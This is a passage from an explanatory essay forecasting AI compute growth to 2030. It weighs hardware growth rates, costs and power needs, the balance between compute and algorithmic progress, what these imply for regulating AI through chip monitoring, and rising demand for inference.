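The fastest growth rate gives 16 times as much hardware in 2030 as the slowest. At 25% a year, the projected training run would be impossible. Even at 2.5-fold a year, it would need a larger share of the world's chips than OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. Training compute has grown faster than the stock of hardware, and it can't do so indefinitely. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer. The largest runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, but four more years at that rate would turn a 90-day run into one lasting almost a year.

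The slowest path, growth of 25%, is unlikely because it would add only four million H100-equivalents in the first year, less than a third of what companies sold in 2025. If sales stayed at their 2025 level and no chips were scrapped, the running stock would more than quadruple in four years.

The fastest path raises the question AI Impacts asked in 2016, whether the world could pay for the hardware. If spending grows by 68% a year, it would rise from about $1 trillion to $8 trillion in four years, or some 8% of today's world product. If performance per dollar improves by only 30% a year, which Epoch AI considers the historical norm for AI chips, spending would have to rise almost 14-fold. Power would also be a problem. If performance per watt keeps improving by 34% a year across the whole stock, 39 times the capacity would need 12 times the electricity, or about 210 gigawatts.

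Growth of 86% a year would be much easier to finance. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, spending would have to increase by 25% a year and would reach about $2.4 trillion. This estimate depends heavily on chips continuing to get cheaper. Easier financing doesn't make 86% the best forecast, because projecting the same rate from 2007 gives totals hundreds of times higher than later counts.

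The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total AI compute grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Continuing to quadruple it each year would then require worldwide capital spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

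### Compute and algorithms

Projections of compute are useful for forecasting AI only if more compute leads to better AI. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues describe this growth as a major driver of better capabilities. Compute is also easier to measure than most other causes of progress. Chips show up in company accounts and records of electricity supply, whereas a better training method may stay secret.

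By contrast, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Training one of these would have taken under 3% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, running for 90 days. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if developers use most of their compute to find better methods and then need relatively little to train the resulting model.

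*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute in the first stage than its predecessor.

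In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's figure for training compute covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. According to the post, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out that later stage.

The experimental evidence on algorithms is less one-sided. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction was a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year, much less than the fivefold annual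 growth in leading models' training compute. But the experiment covered only the first stage of training and only public methods, so it leaves out much of what Kaplan describes.

It may also have been too small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much less compute the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needs than the older LSTM. The reduction is 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives a 91-fold reduction. If many algorithms work like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on having more compute, and slower hardware growth would slow algorithmic progress too. This is a good reason not to treat hardware and algorithms as independent in a forecast.

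The disagreement matters for proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large groups of chips. The LessWrong post raises the concern that if 10^26 operations are enough for a leading model, unmonitored groups of chips could soon become dangerous. By the calculation above, regulators would have to track groups as small as 0.2% of the running stock, and that share shrinks as the stock grows. An owner willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need a quarter as many chips.

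Training that needed less compute would not leave the world with spare chips either, because developers also need chips to serve users. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The world's stock of chips already limits inference, even though one training run uses a fraction of a percent of it.
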